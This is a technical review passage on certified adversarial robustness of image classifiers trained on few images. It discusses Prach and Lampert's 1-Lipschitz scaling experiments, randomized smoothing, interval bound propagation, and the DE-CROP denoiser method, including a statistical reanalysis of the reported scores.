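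Prach and Lampert interpret the three data sets as parts of one S-shaped curve of certified accuracy against the logarithm of training-set size. The curve is flat near chance, roughly straight in the middle, and flat again near 100%. CIFAR-10 lies mostly on the straight part. For a new image data set, the accuracy lost by halving the training set depends on where the data set lies on the curve, so the CIFAR-10 slope is only a first guess.

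Results for the smallest training sets also depend on which images happen to be drawn. In a random sample of 48 CIFAR-10 images, there is about a one in three chance that some class has at most one example. The plotted curves come from one research group and three datasets of very small images, so the slope could be different for large photographs or medical scans.

### Why the logarithm of the training-set size?

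Prach and Lampert do not claim to know why certified accuracy follows the logarithm of the training set size, but they offer two rough explanations. One assumes that the result for a test image depends on only a few training examples, such as the k most similar. When the n-th example is added, the chance that it replaces one of these is about k/n. As the training set grows from n to 2n, these chances add up to about 0.69k, whatever n is. Doubling from 500 to 1,000 examples therefore produces about as many replacements as doubling from 25,000 to 50,000. If each replacement helps about equally, every doubling adds the same number of points to certified accuracy.

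The other explanation is that certified accuracy depends on the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. If photographs have an effective dimension of about 28, as Prach and Lampert estimate for CIFAR-10, this distance is proportional to n^(−1/28), where n is the number of training images. Halving the training set then increases the distance by only 2.5%, and cutting the set to 1% of its size increases it by 18%. Over this range, each halving adds nearly the same distance, so certified accuracy would fall by nearly the same amount each time if it depended directly on distance.

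There is some evidence for that dependence. Prach and Lampert observed that 1-Lipschitz networks do better, on average, on test images that have a training image nearby, at least when they measured nearness by the angle between the images. This observation fits both explanations equally well.

### Longer training is a poor substitute

If certified networks are just slow to learn, training longer on the same images should make up for having fewer of them. Prach and Lampert tested this by training on a fixed dataset for between 24 and about 30,000 epochs.

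Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from around 45% to a little over 60% as training time increased, with each doubling adding less than the one before. By the rule of 5 points per doubling, ten doublings of the data would add about 50 points. Prach and Lampert conclude that the number of images is the main bottleneck for these networks, although they expect extra computation to help more once there are more images.

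Compute can also be a limit. According to Prach and Lampert, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks would, with the techniques of that time, take far more computation than training a large language model. That estimate applies to the highest levels of robustness, whereas someone with 500 images has enough compute to train for as many epochs as they like.

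### Do the networks fail on their own training images?

A network can do badly on test images because it underfits (fails to learn the training set) or because it overfits (learns the training set but fails to generalize). Researchers have suspected that certified training causes underfitting. A 1-Lipschitz constraint rules out most of the functions an ordinary network can compute, and perhaps none of the remaining ones separates the classes by a wide enough margin.

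Certified accuracy on the training images distinguishes the two cases. Prach and Lampert give these results for 1-Lipschitz and standard networks trained with the usual random cropping, flipping and masking of images. The lower two rows use images with their 512 strongest principal components removed.

| Images | Measure | Training set | Test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Ordinary accuracy, standard network | 100% | 94% | 6 |
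| Complete | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network | 93% | 62% | 31 |
| Faint components only | Ordinary accuracy, standard network | 100% | 85% | 15 |
| Faint components only | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network | 9% | 9% | 0 |

The last row shows underfitting. Without their strong components, the images are too close together for a 1-Lipschitz network to put wide margins between them, so it fails on both the training and test sets. On complete images, the same kind of network certifies 93% of the training set, so most of its test errors are failures to generalize. The gap between training and test accuracy is about five times as large for certified accuracy as for ordinary accuracy.

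Prach and Lampert then tried to make the networks overfit as much as possible. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 epochs without randomly altering the images. They also raised an offset in the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, from its usual 1/4 to √2. The loss function subtracts this offset from the score of the right class, so that class must lead by more than the offset to still have the highest score. A lead of √2 is what certifies a radius of 1.

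Both networks fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected one certified almost all of the 50,000 training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. On test images, both networks did much worse at every radius.

Such a fit is possible because CIFAR-10 images are far apart. Two images of different classes can both have a certified radius of 1 only if they are at least 2 apart. The effective-dimension estimate above puts a typical image roughly 9 away from its nearest neighbour. A network can therefore surround almost every training image with a certified region of radius 1 and still leave undetermined most of the space between these regions, which is where new images fall.

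This result also rules out too small a network as the cause of the drop in certified accuracy when the training set shrinks. A network that certifies nearly all of the 50,000 images also certifies nearly all of the images in a typical subset of 500, with the same weights. Prach and Lampert conclude that their networks have enough capacity for the current number of images, but that larger networks would probably help with a hundred times as many.

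Two other results in Prach's thesis support this conclusion. He compared many ways of building 1-Lipschitz layers and found that they reach fairly similar certified accuracy, although some need far more computation than others. He also proved that networks with the activation function most common in this field cannot represent certain simple 1-Lipschitz functions. He designed a replacement that can, but it hardly changed certified accuracy. If limited expressive power were keeping certified accuracy low, removing part of that limit should have raised it more.

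### One architecture, two loss functions

An architecture can fit its training set and still generalize poorly. Networks built for certification lack several parts that ordinary image networks rely on, including batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, and max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region of the image. These omissions might be why 1-Lipschitz networks do poorly on new images.

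Prach and Lampert tested this with a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that they could train towards either goal. They initialized it with random orthogonal weights and moved the normalization from the network into the loss function, so the network stayed 1-Lipschitz. The loss divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t, subtracts 1 from the correct class's score, and then applies cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class.

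The constant t determines whether the size of the margin matters. Suppose the right class scores a and the other nine score 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3a. When t = 0, the division turns every positive a into 3.3, so margins of 0.001 and 1 give the same result. When t = 1/10, a margin of 0.001 becomes 0.01 and a margin of 1 becomes 2.5, so the network can lower its loss by widening its margins.

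| t | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified test accuracy at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 1/10 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

With t = 0, the network's accuracy on unaltered images was within a point of a standard network's, so the missing layers do not prevent it from generalizing. With t = 1/10, it reached the usual level of certified accuracy. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

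The experiment rules out the explanation that 1-Lipschitz architectures generalize badly whatever they are trained for. It does not show why the robust version generalizes worse, but one likely reason is that a robust network cannot use faint features.

### Better results from the same images

The smoothed classifier does better than 1-Lipschitz networks trained on the same images, so data is not the only thing limiting those networks. Prach describes a "huge gap" between the two and takes it as proof that better models are possible on limited data. The smoothed classifier's base network also needed only 100 epochs on the full set, compared with 3,000 for the 1-Lipschitz networks.

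Prach and Lampert only estimated the smoothing results, but these can be compared with real certificates. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 has almost the same noise level, and its certified accuracy falls from 83% at radius 0 to 60% at radius 0.25. Linear interpolation gives about 70% at radius 0.14, so smoothing's advantage over 62% is probably real. By the 5-point rule, this 8-point gap equals the gain from a little more than one and a half doublings of the training set.

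Part of the shortfall of 1-Lipschitz networks comes from the method. This qualifies the claim by Prach and Lampert that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance. The amount of data did have the largest effect of the things they varied, and the smoothed classifier also lost accuracy when they removed images. Prach suggests training a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate the function that smoothing produces, which might combine the better accuracy with a certificate that takes one run of the network. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap this would close.

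Prach and Lampert found that, after long training, the convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks reached very similar certified accuracy on every data set. This is surprising because convolution greatly helps ordinary image classification by supplying knowledge about images that the network would otherwise have to learn from examples, and one would expect such knowledge to matter most when examples are scarce. Since convolution brought little benefit in certified training, a designer with few images cannot count on it to make up for the shortage.

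### Overfitting that sets in during training

"Overfitting" can also mean that test performance gets worse as training continues, which happens in adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice and Wong (2020) measured error on CIFAR-10 images altered by a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. Shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100, the error on attacked test images was 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

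Stopping training early avoids most of this damage. For ℓ2 attacks of length 128/255, or about 0.5, Rice and Wong used it to cut the uncertified robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

In the compute experiment, the 1-Lipschitz networks' certified accuracy on test images rose with more epochs on a fixed training set and then flattened, without the late decline that adversarial training shows. The networks still overfit in the sense that they do far better on training images than on test images.

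This may not hold for very small training sets, which would change how to read the scaling curve. Because Prach and Lampert held the compute constant, a network trained on 500 images went through them about 300,000 times. If certified accuracy peaks early and then declines with so few images, a network stopped at its peak would do better, and the curve overstates how much accuracy is lost to scarcity. Early stopping, however, requires setting aside images to measure accuracy during training. Setting aside a few thousand hardly matters with 50,000 images, but setting aside 100 of 500 shrinks the training set by about a third of a halving, which lowers certified accuracy by 1.6 points under the 5-point rule. Those 100 images would also give only a rough idea of when to stop.

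### An error that more images cannot remove

A smoothed classifier loses some accuracy even with unlimited training data. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) isolated this loss by assuming that the learner finds the ideal classifier for its training distribution. They asked how much smoothing reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, and whether training with noise makes the reduction smaller.

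A one-dimensional example like theirs shows both effects. Class 1 occupies two intervals of length 1, separated by a gap of 0.4, and everything else is class 0. Test inputs are spread evenly over the 2.4 units covered by the intervals and the gap. For each input, the smoothed classifier predicts the majority class in a window of width 4.4 around it. No window can contain more than 2 units of class 1, less than half its width, so the classifier always predicts class 0 and is wrong on 83% of the inputs.

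When the base classifier is trained with noise spread over a window of 1.6, three quarters of the noisy training points in the middle of the gap come from class 1, so it learns to label the gap as class 1 too. Class 1 then gets up to 2.4 of the 4.4 units in the vote, which is more than half. The vote goes to class 1 throughout and is wrong only in the gap, on 17% of the inputs.

The same training noise could not fill a gap wider than 0.8, half the training window, and would bring no benefit. Pal and Sulam generalized this into a condition on the distance between regions of the same class. They proved that training noise only does harm on some data with widely separated regions, and that it helps on some data with closely spaced ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some amount of training noise always helped, which suggests that real images resemble the closely spaced case. The best training noise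 often differed from the noise used for certification, although most people set the two equal.

Pal and Sulam extend their upper bound on the lost accuracy to classifiers learned from data, which are not ideal. They add a term for the share of inputs that the learned and ideal classifiers label differently. The bound depends on the size of the training set only through this term. More images can bring the learned classifier closer to the ideal, but if the smoothing window is too wide for the structure of the data, even the ideal classifier makes mistakes. In the example, the vote is wrong in the gap regardless of the number of training points.

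Someone with a small training set can run the certification procedure on some of the training images, which takes little extra work, and compare the accuracy with that on the test images. If training accuracy is much higher, more images would probably help. If training accuracy is low under the certification noise, a different noise level may work better.

### Does interval-bound training underfit?

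Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2019, constrains a network differently. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out the calculation, which starts from a box containing every input within ε of the image in each pixel value, the ℓ∞ version of a radius. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the new box is centred at W times the old centre and extends |W|ε to either side, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. After the last layer, the method gives a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score. If all these bounds are positive, no input in the original box can change the prediction. Training uses the bounds in place of the ordinary scores.

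The boxes always contain every possible output, but they are often much larger than necessary. For example, a layer that turns two numbers x and y into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 preserves all distances, and applying it twice gives back the original numbers. But the box grows by a factor of √2 each time. After ten such layers, the numbers are the same as at the start and the box is 32 times as wide, whereas a 1-Lipschitz bound would not have grown.

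Training gives useful certificates only if it finds weights that keep the boxes small, and this excludes many networks that are in fact robust. Underfitting is therefore a more plausible danger here than for 1-Lipschitz networks, where the experiments rule it out. This argument is based on how the bounds work, and a measurement would have to confirm it. It would be enough to compare certified accuracy on the training and test images, using the same ε and the same bounds, as Prach and Lampert did for 1-Lipschitz networks.

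The outcome would show anyone with few images whether collecting more is likely to help. Suppose an interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 50% on its training images and 47% on the test images. Ten times as many training images could hardly raise the test figure much above 50%, so collecting them would be a waste, and a small training set would lower certified accuracy less than it does for a 1-Lipschitz network. If the figures were 90% and 47%, the network would be short of data in the same way as the 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10.

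## What happens when a denoiser is trained on a few hundred images?

In *DE-CROP*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in January 2023, Gaurav Kumar Nayak, Ruchit Rawal and Anirban Chakraborty trained a denoiser on 1% of the usual images. The standard training method failed almost completely, even though the denoiser seems to have an easier job than the classifiers in Prach and Lampert's experiments, which had to learn everything from the images that were left. The denoiser is placed in front of a classifier that has already learned from the full training set, so it only has to remove noise. They also proposed a remedy, which restores much of the accuracy at small radii.

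### A fully trained classifier and a small share of its data

Nayak and colleagues consider a commercial setting in which a provider trains a classifier on a large private dataset and lets clients use it. The clients get only a few of the training images, because the full set is proprietary or too large to send. A client who wants certificates can't retrain the classifier, so they train a denoiser instead.

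For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 110-layer network trained on all 50,000 training images. The denoiser was DnCNN, a stack of 17 convolutional layers, and it was trained on 500 images, 50 from each class. For Mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the denoiser was trained on 10% of the training images.

The denoiser's targets are the classifier's own labels, as in Salman and colleagues' better-performing method, so the client is short of images but does not need annotations. This "stability" objective comes from *Black-box Smoothing* (2020), the first version of their paper.

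A provider who holds all 50,000 images could train the denoiser on them and supply it with the classifier, so the problem arises only when the provider doesn't. A hospital with 500 scans of a rare disease is in a different and probably worse position, since there may be no classifier trained on 50,000 similar scans.

### How precise are the scores?

The CIFAR-10 scores in *DE-CROP* appear to come from 500 test images. Nearly all of them are multiples of 0.2%, the share of one image in 500. Nayak and colleagues also took their certification settings from Salman and colleagues, whose published code they used to run the baseline. Following that code's instructions means certifying every twentieth image of the CIFAR-10 test set, which makes 500. The only scores that are not all multiples of 0.2% are averages over three runs, and these are also consistent with 500 images per run. For example,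 52.46% is 787 out of 1,500, truncated to two decimal places.

With 500 test images, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points for a score near 50%, 3.9 points near 27% and 2.5 points near 9%. Comparisons between two denoisers can be more precise because both are tested on the same 500 images. Only the images that one denoiser gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If there are m of these, a difference of less than about 2√m images could easily be chance. Suppose one denoiser certifies 18 more images than another. The difference is probably real if they disagree on 60 images, where the threshold is 2√60 ≈ 15, but the result is unclear if they disagree on 120, where the threshold is about 22.

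This calculation covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test images. Nayak and colleagues selected 500 training images once and kept them fixed, so their tables don't show how much the results would change with a different 500.

The protocol also makes the largest radius very hard to certify, so scores near zero there are unsurprising. *Black-box Smoothing* uses 10,000 noise draws per image and an error rate of 0.001. With these settings and σ = 0.25, an image has a certified radius of 0.75 only if at most 3 of its 10,000 noisy copies are assigned to another class.

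### From 50,000 images to 500

Nayak and colleagues first trained denoisers by the standard method on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and on subsets of 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 500 images (20%, 10%, 5% and 1%). At noise level σ = 0.50, accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 were both significantly lower with 500 training images than with 50,000.

They did most of their other experiments with 500 images and σ = 0.25. In this setting, the standard method gave 20.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 4.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, below the 10% certified by always giving the same answer. The better-informed denoiser of Salman and colleagues, trained on all 50,000 images, had reached 72% and 56%.

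The loss at radius 0.25 is about 51 points. A 1-Lipschitz network trained from scratch loses about 33 points when its training set shrinks by the same factor, according to the rule of 5 points per halving. The two figures come from different methods and slightly different radii, so the comparison is rough. The denoiser's larger loss is still surprising, because the classifier behind it was trained on every image.

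### Regularization and augmentation

The usual remedies for overfitting are to restrict the network's weights or to vary the training images. Nayak and colleagues tried both on the 500 images. L1 regularization adds a penalty for the absolute size of the weights, and L2 regularization adds one for their squares. They kept L2 when they tested the different kinds of augmentation (certified accuracy in %, σ = 0.25):

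| Training of the denoiser | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 20.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| L1 | 22.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 27.8 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| L2 + light augmentation | 29.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| L2 + medium augmentation | 26.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 + strong augmentation | 21.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| L2 + mixup | 24.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 + cutmix | 19.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

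Light augmentation crops the image at random and mirrors it half the time. Medium augmentation applies one change from a longer list, which also includes turning the image upside down, shifting it and rotating it by up to 10 degrees. Strong augmentation applies the whole list in sequence. Mixup blends two images, and cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another.

With L2 regularization, 36 more unaltered test images were classified correctly. That is more than chance would explain, even if the denoisers trained with and without it never succeeded on the same image. Light augmentation added 10 more, which could be luck. Strong augmentation and cutmix clearly did harm, with 34 and 40 fewer images correct than with L2 alone. Mixup had 18 fewer, which is weaker evidence of harm.

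Nayak and colleagues suspect that strong augmentation, which normally helps when images are scarce, did not help here because the classifier mislabels heavily altered images and so passes misleading gradients to the denoiser. The classifier also supplies the denoiser's training target. If it labels an upside-down ship as an aeroplane, the denoiser learns to make noisy upside-down ships look like aeroplanes. Ordinary training would avoid this by keeping the human label "ship".

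The explanation is plausible, but *DE-CROP* doesn't report how often the classifier changed its label on altered images, which would be the simplest check. A second possible reason is that test images are never upside down or half cat and half lorry, so a denoiser trained on images like these uses part of its training to learn features it will never need. *Black-box Smoothing* used crops and mirror images to train the classifiers themselves. If Nayak and colleagues did the same, light augmentation produced the same variations that their classifier was already trained to handle.

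### Why should a denoiser overfit?

A denoiser for certification has to preserve whatever the classifier uses to recognize the object, and much of that is faint. This makes denoising harder to learn from a few images than it sounds, even though noise looks the same everywhere.

Prach and Lampert's standard network could still label most CIFAR-10 images from components 513–3072, which hold only 2% of the images' variance. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all components, so 83% of its variance falls on these 2,560. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so at σ = 0.25 the noise has about as much total variance as the images. In these components, the noise variance is therefore roughly forty times that of the images.

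No filter can recover most of this detail directly from the noisy picture. The denoiser has to infer it from the large shapes that survive, so it must have learned which details usually accompany which shapes. It has to learn this from its training images, and 50 cat pictures show few of the ways fur, ears and background can combine.

The standard objective makes the problem worse because it provides only one target per image, a class out of ten. A denoiser could meet all 500 targets by recognizing the training images through the noise and adding a pattern that the classifier assigns to the right class, without learning anything about new images. The classifier was also trained on the same 500 images and probably labels them more confidently than new ones. A crude reconstruction may therefore be classified correctly for a training image but not for a test image.

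Training the denoiser to reconstruct the clean pixels would be a stricter objective, with 3,072 target numbers per image instead of one label. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this objective is the weaker choice on the full training set. It could be the better choice with 500 images, since pixel targets are much harder to satisfy with a shortcut. *DE-CROP* does not test this, although the published code makes the test easy to run.

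Nayak and colleagues explain the problem using the classifier's features, the numbers it computes for each image. They plotted these features for one CIFAR-10 class with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane so that similar points stay close together. The few available images cover only part of the region that the whole class occupies. They think the denoiser fails on test images whose features lie in the uncovered parts, and that the remedy is to generate training images whose features lie there too.

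### Boundary samples and interpolated samples

Generative models could supply extra images, but they are hard to train on so few examples. Nayak and colleagues instead use the classifier to make two altered versions of each of the 500 images.

The first is a boundary sample, an adversarial example made with a fixed limit on the change to any one pixel. The changes move the picture just across one of the classifier's class boundaries.

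The second is an interpolated sample, which is meant to lie between the original and the boundary sample in feature space. It takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original and on the boundary sample, and record the logits, the scores for each class before the classifier converts them into probabilities.
2. Mix the two sets of logits, giving weight α to the original and 1 − α to the boundary sample.
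3. Start again from the original image and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its logits match the mixture.

Suppose the classifier scores an original picture 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and scores its boundary sample 4 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". With α = 0.5, the interpolated sample should score 6 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog". Blending the two pictures pixel by pixel would not guarantee these scores, because the classifier isn't linear.

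The classifier never changes, so the program makes both samples once, before training starts, and not at every step as in adversarial training.

### Four losses

The altered images need targets, and the label that the classifier gives to a boundary sample is wrong by design. Nayak and colleagues therefore use the original image as the target. They add Gaussian noise to a boundary sample, pass it through the denoiser and the classifier, and compare the result with what the classifier computes for the clean original. To do well, the denoiser has to remove the noise and also undo the adversarial change. Training combines four losses:

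- **Label agreement.** This is the standard objective. The classifier should give a noisy original, once denoised, the same label as the clean one.
- **Cosine similarity.** The logits of a denoised boundary or interpolated sample should point in the same direction as the logits of the clean original. Only the proportions count, so scores of 8 and 2 match scores of 4 and 1 perfectly.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy.** This loss compares two collections of features instead of individual pairs. It adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it is close to zero when both collections have the same distribution. The collections here are the features of the denoised generated samples and those of the clean originals, taken just before the classifier's last layer.
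- **Domain discriminator.** A small additional network with one hidden layer learns to tell the features of clean originals from those of denoised ones. The training program reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the denoiser, so the denoiser learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart.

The cosine and discrepancy losses have a weight of 4 each, and the other two have a weight of 1.

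The cosine loss gives the denoiser much more information than a label would. Logits show, for example, that a particular cat looks a little like a dog and nothing like a lorry, and the classifier learned these resemblances from all 50,000 images. The denoiser is trained on only 500 images, but it benefits indirectly from the other 49,500 through the logits and the attacks.

### What each part adds

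Nayak and colleagues added the components one at a time, starting from L2 regularization with light augmentation:

| Training of the denoiser | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| + cosine loss on boundary samples | 31.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| + interpolated samples | 48.8 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| + domain discriminator | 54.0 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
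| + maximum mean discrepancy | 57.6 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

The complete method nearly doubles accuracy on unaltered images and triples certified accuracy at radius 0.25. These gains are far too large to be due to the chance selection of test images. Nayak and colleagues also found that the method did better than standard denoised smoothing at all four noise levels they tried, from 0.12 to 1.00, with a second denoiser architecture called MemNet, and on Mini-ImageNet.

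The effects of the individual steps are less certain. Boundary samples alone gained 9 test images at radius 0 and lost 7 at radius 0.25, which amounts to no effect. The discrepancy loss gained 18 images at radius 0, which is convincing only if the last two denoisers in the table disagreed on fewer than about 85 of the 500 test images. Its gain of 6 at radius 0.25 means very little. Only adding interpolated samples made a large difference, gaining 86 images at radius 0 and 71 at radius 0.25.

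The full method leaves most of the loss at larger radii. At radius 0, it closes about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the denoiser that Salman and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10, but at radius 0.25 it closes less than two fifths.

By the 5-point rule, a 1-Lipschitz network trained from scratch on 500 images should certify about 29% of test images at radius 0.14. Interpolating between the columns of the table gives about 40% for the full method at that radius and about 18% for the baseline. Without the remedy, someone with 500 images might do better to train a Lipschitz network than to use the pretrained classifier, although both interpolated figures are rough and the 29% is a projection.

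### Are the boundary samples necessary?

The supplement to *DE-CROP* includes a variant without boundary samples. It makes interpolated samples by mixing the logits of two random images from the same class, which requires no attack. Over three runs, it averaged 52.5%, 20.3%, 5.8% and 0.4% at the four radii. It provides 82% of the full method's gain over the baseline at radius 0 and 61% at radius 0.25.

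To judge what remains, one can use another experiment from the same supplement, in which Nayak and colleagues made the boundary samples with three different attacks:

| Source of the boundary samples | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same-class mixing, mean of three runs) | 52.5 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | 57.6 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| AutoAttack | 53.2 | 29.2 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
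| DeepFool | 54.4 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 1.8 |

At radius 0, AutoAttack does hardly better than no attack, and the three attacks average less than 3 points above same-class mixing. Nayak and colleagues chose projected gradient descent for the main paper because it had the highest accuracy at radius 0. They apparently chose it using the same test images as for the final results, so 57.6% is probably a little too high. At radius 0.25, however, all three attacks beat same-class mixing by 6 to 9 points. Boundary samples seem to help there, though less than the whole method's 18-point gain might suggest.

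### The losses without the new images

*DE-CROP* attributes its main gain to the greater diversity of the training images. The ablation can't confirm this, because it always adds new images and new losses together. Nayak and colleagues define the cosine and discrepancy losses only for generated samples. They define the discriminator loss on the original images, but never tested it on those 500 images alone.

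The missing experiment is close to one that Nayak and colleagues did run. The mixing weight α determines how far an interpolated sample is from its original. At α = 1, the mixed logits are those of the original, so the pixel adjustment, which starts from the original image, changes nothing, and the cosine loss applies to the unaltered image. Nayak and colleagues tried α = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and got similar results, which they took as evidence that the method needs little tuning. The similar results also raise the possibility that α = 1 would have worked equally well.

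Increasing the number of interpolated samples per image from one to two or five made no difference, which also suggests that the denoiser's problem was not a lack of diversity.

In the row with boundary samples alone, the denoiser was also trained with the cosine loss but gained almost nothing, which suggests that richer targets are not enough. But boundary samples may be poor training data. They train the denoiser to turn an image that the classifier sees as a dog back into a cat, which it never needs to do at test time. Interpolated samples usually stay closer to the originals, so the loss may work better on them.

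The combination works, so a practitioner can copy the whole recipe with some confidence. But without the control run, any interpretation of the ablation would have little support, so someone who wants to improve the recipe doesn't know whether to look for better images or better targets.

### Too few images, or too little training?

Nayak and colleagues say that the standard denoiser "severely overfits" the small training set. The gain from L2 regularization supports this claim, but the paper doesn't report certified accuracy on the 500 training images, which would be the most direct evidence. That measurement distinguished overfitting from underfitting for 1-Lipschitz networks.

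Without this figure, insufficient training remains a possible cause. The supplement to *DE-CROP* gives one schedule for the denoiser, 600 epochs. If every budget used it, the denoiser trained on 50,000 images would have processed 30 million image views, and the one trained on 500 only 300,000. Because the learning rate drops as the epochs pass, the second denoiser would have had a hundredth of the updates before its steps became very small. Prach and Lampert avoided this problem by adding epochs as they removed images.

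The remedy may also have increased the amount of training. With two generated samples per original, the denoiser processes three images for every one the baseline processes. The complete method adds the discriminator only after a first round of training with the other three losses, so it probably also trains for longer. Some of the improvement over the baseline could come from this extra training.

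The suspicion also applies to another comparison in the paper, where a classifier retrained with noise on the same 500 images fell to 10% at every radius. Training the baseline denoiser for 60,000 epochs instead of 600 would show how much of the loss is due to the missing images. With only 500 images, this would take no more computation than the full-data run.

### Larger budgets, closed classifiers and later methods

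Nayak and colleagues tested their own method on the same range of training set sizes and found large gains with few images but only a limited benefit with many. A client with half of the provider's data could reasonably skip the method's extra steps.

The method requires the classifier's gradients. When only the classifier's predictions were available, Nayak and colleagues trained the denoiser using a second model that imitated the classifier, and accuracy fell only slightly.

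No one seems to have independently replicated the 500-image results, and research since 2024 has mostly moved away from training small denoisers. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) objects that denoised smoothing needs a separate denoiser for each type and level of noise, and instead adapts the classifier to noisy images. A client with 500 images would have to train every denoiser on those same images, so trying several noise levels takes more computing time but no additional data.

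*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) keeps the denoiser and fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images, because certified robustness depends on how accurately the classifier labels them. Nayak and colleagues addressed the same mismatch between denoiser and classifier by adapting only the denoiser, since their clients may not modify the classifier. A client who can modify the classifier could combine the two approaches, but fine-tuning it on 500 images also risks overfitting.

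Other researchers start with a component already trained on a large dataset, so the denoiser doesn't have to learn what cats look like from the client's 50 examples. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) describes a method that pretrains a network on a collection such as ImageNet and then continues the pretraining with noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers with diffusion models, which are image generators that learn by removing noise.

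## How does scarcity change the trade-off between accuracy and radius?

Training on few images lowers certified accuracy at every radius, and lowers it most at large radii. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, *DE-CROP* reached 57.6% accuracy on unaltered images, four fifths of the 72% that Salman and colleagues reached with all 50,000. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27.2%, only about half of their 56%. The radius formula explains most of this pattern.

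### The curve as a distribution of votes

An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius r if the base classifier gives the right class to a large enough share of its noisy copies. Rearranging R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives that share: p_A must be at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.25 the requirements are:

| Radius | p_A needed | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 34 points |
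| 0.50 | 0.977 | 14 points |
| 0.75 | 0.9987 | 2 points |

The accuracy–radius curve therefore shows how p_A is distributed across the test images. Its height at radius 0.25 is the share of images on which the right class gets at least 84.1% of the votes.

When p_A is close to 1, a small drop in it shrinks the certified radius considerably. An image whose p_A falls from 0.9987 to 0.977 loses a third of its radius, although the base classifier still labels almost every noisy copy correctly. The image still counts as correct at radius 0, because p_A remains above one half. A modest loss of confidence therefore removes the large radii while barely changing accuracy on unaltered images.

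### Fitting the 500-image curves

*DE-CROP* does not report p_A for individual images, but its four percentages per denoiser are enough for a rough reconstruction, which is not in the paper. Let z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A now stands for the true class's share of the votes. Suppose z is normally distributed over the test images, with mean m and standard deviation s. At σ = 0.25, each unit of z adds 0.25 to the radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is then Φ((m − r/σ)/s).

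The standard method, with regularization and light augmentation, scored 29.8% at radius 0 and 9.2% at 0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.298) = −0.53 and Φ⁻¹(0.092) = −1.33, the two equations are m/s = −0.53 and (m − 1)/s = −1.33. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1/s = 0.80, so the spread s is 1.25 and the mean m is −0.66. The same steps for the complete *DE-CROP* method give a mean of 0.24 and the same spread.

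The fit does not use the results at radii 0.50 and 0.75, so those results can be used to test it. The table also includes two classifiers trained on all 50,000 images. One uses the better-informed denoiser of Salman and colleagues. The other is a network trained with noise, for which *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) reports 76.6%, 61.2%, 42.2% and 25.1% at the four radii.

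| Classifier | Mean | Spread | r = 0.50, fitted / measured | r = 0.75, fitted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, 500 images, standard method | −0.66 | 1.25 | 1.7% / 1.4% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Denoiser, 500 images, *DE-CROP* | 0.24 | 1.25 | 8.0% / 9.2% | 1.4% / 2.2% |
| Denoiser, 50,000 images | 1.35 | 2.3 | 39% / at most 41% | 24% / at most 28% |
| Noise-trained network, 50,000 images | 1.65 | 2.3 | 44% / 42% | 27% / 25% |

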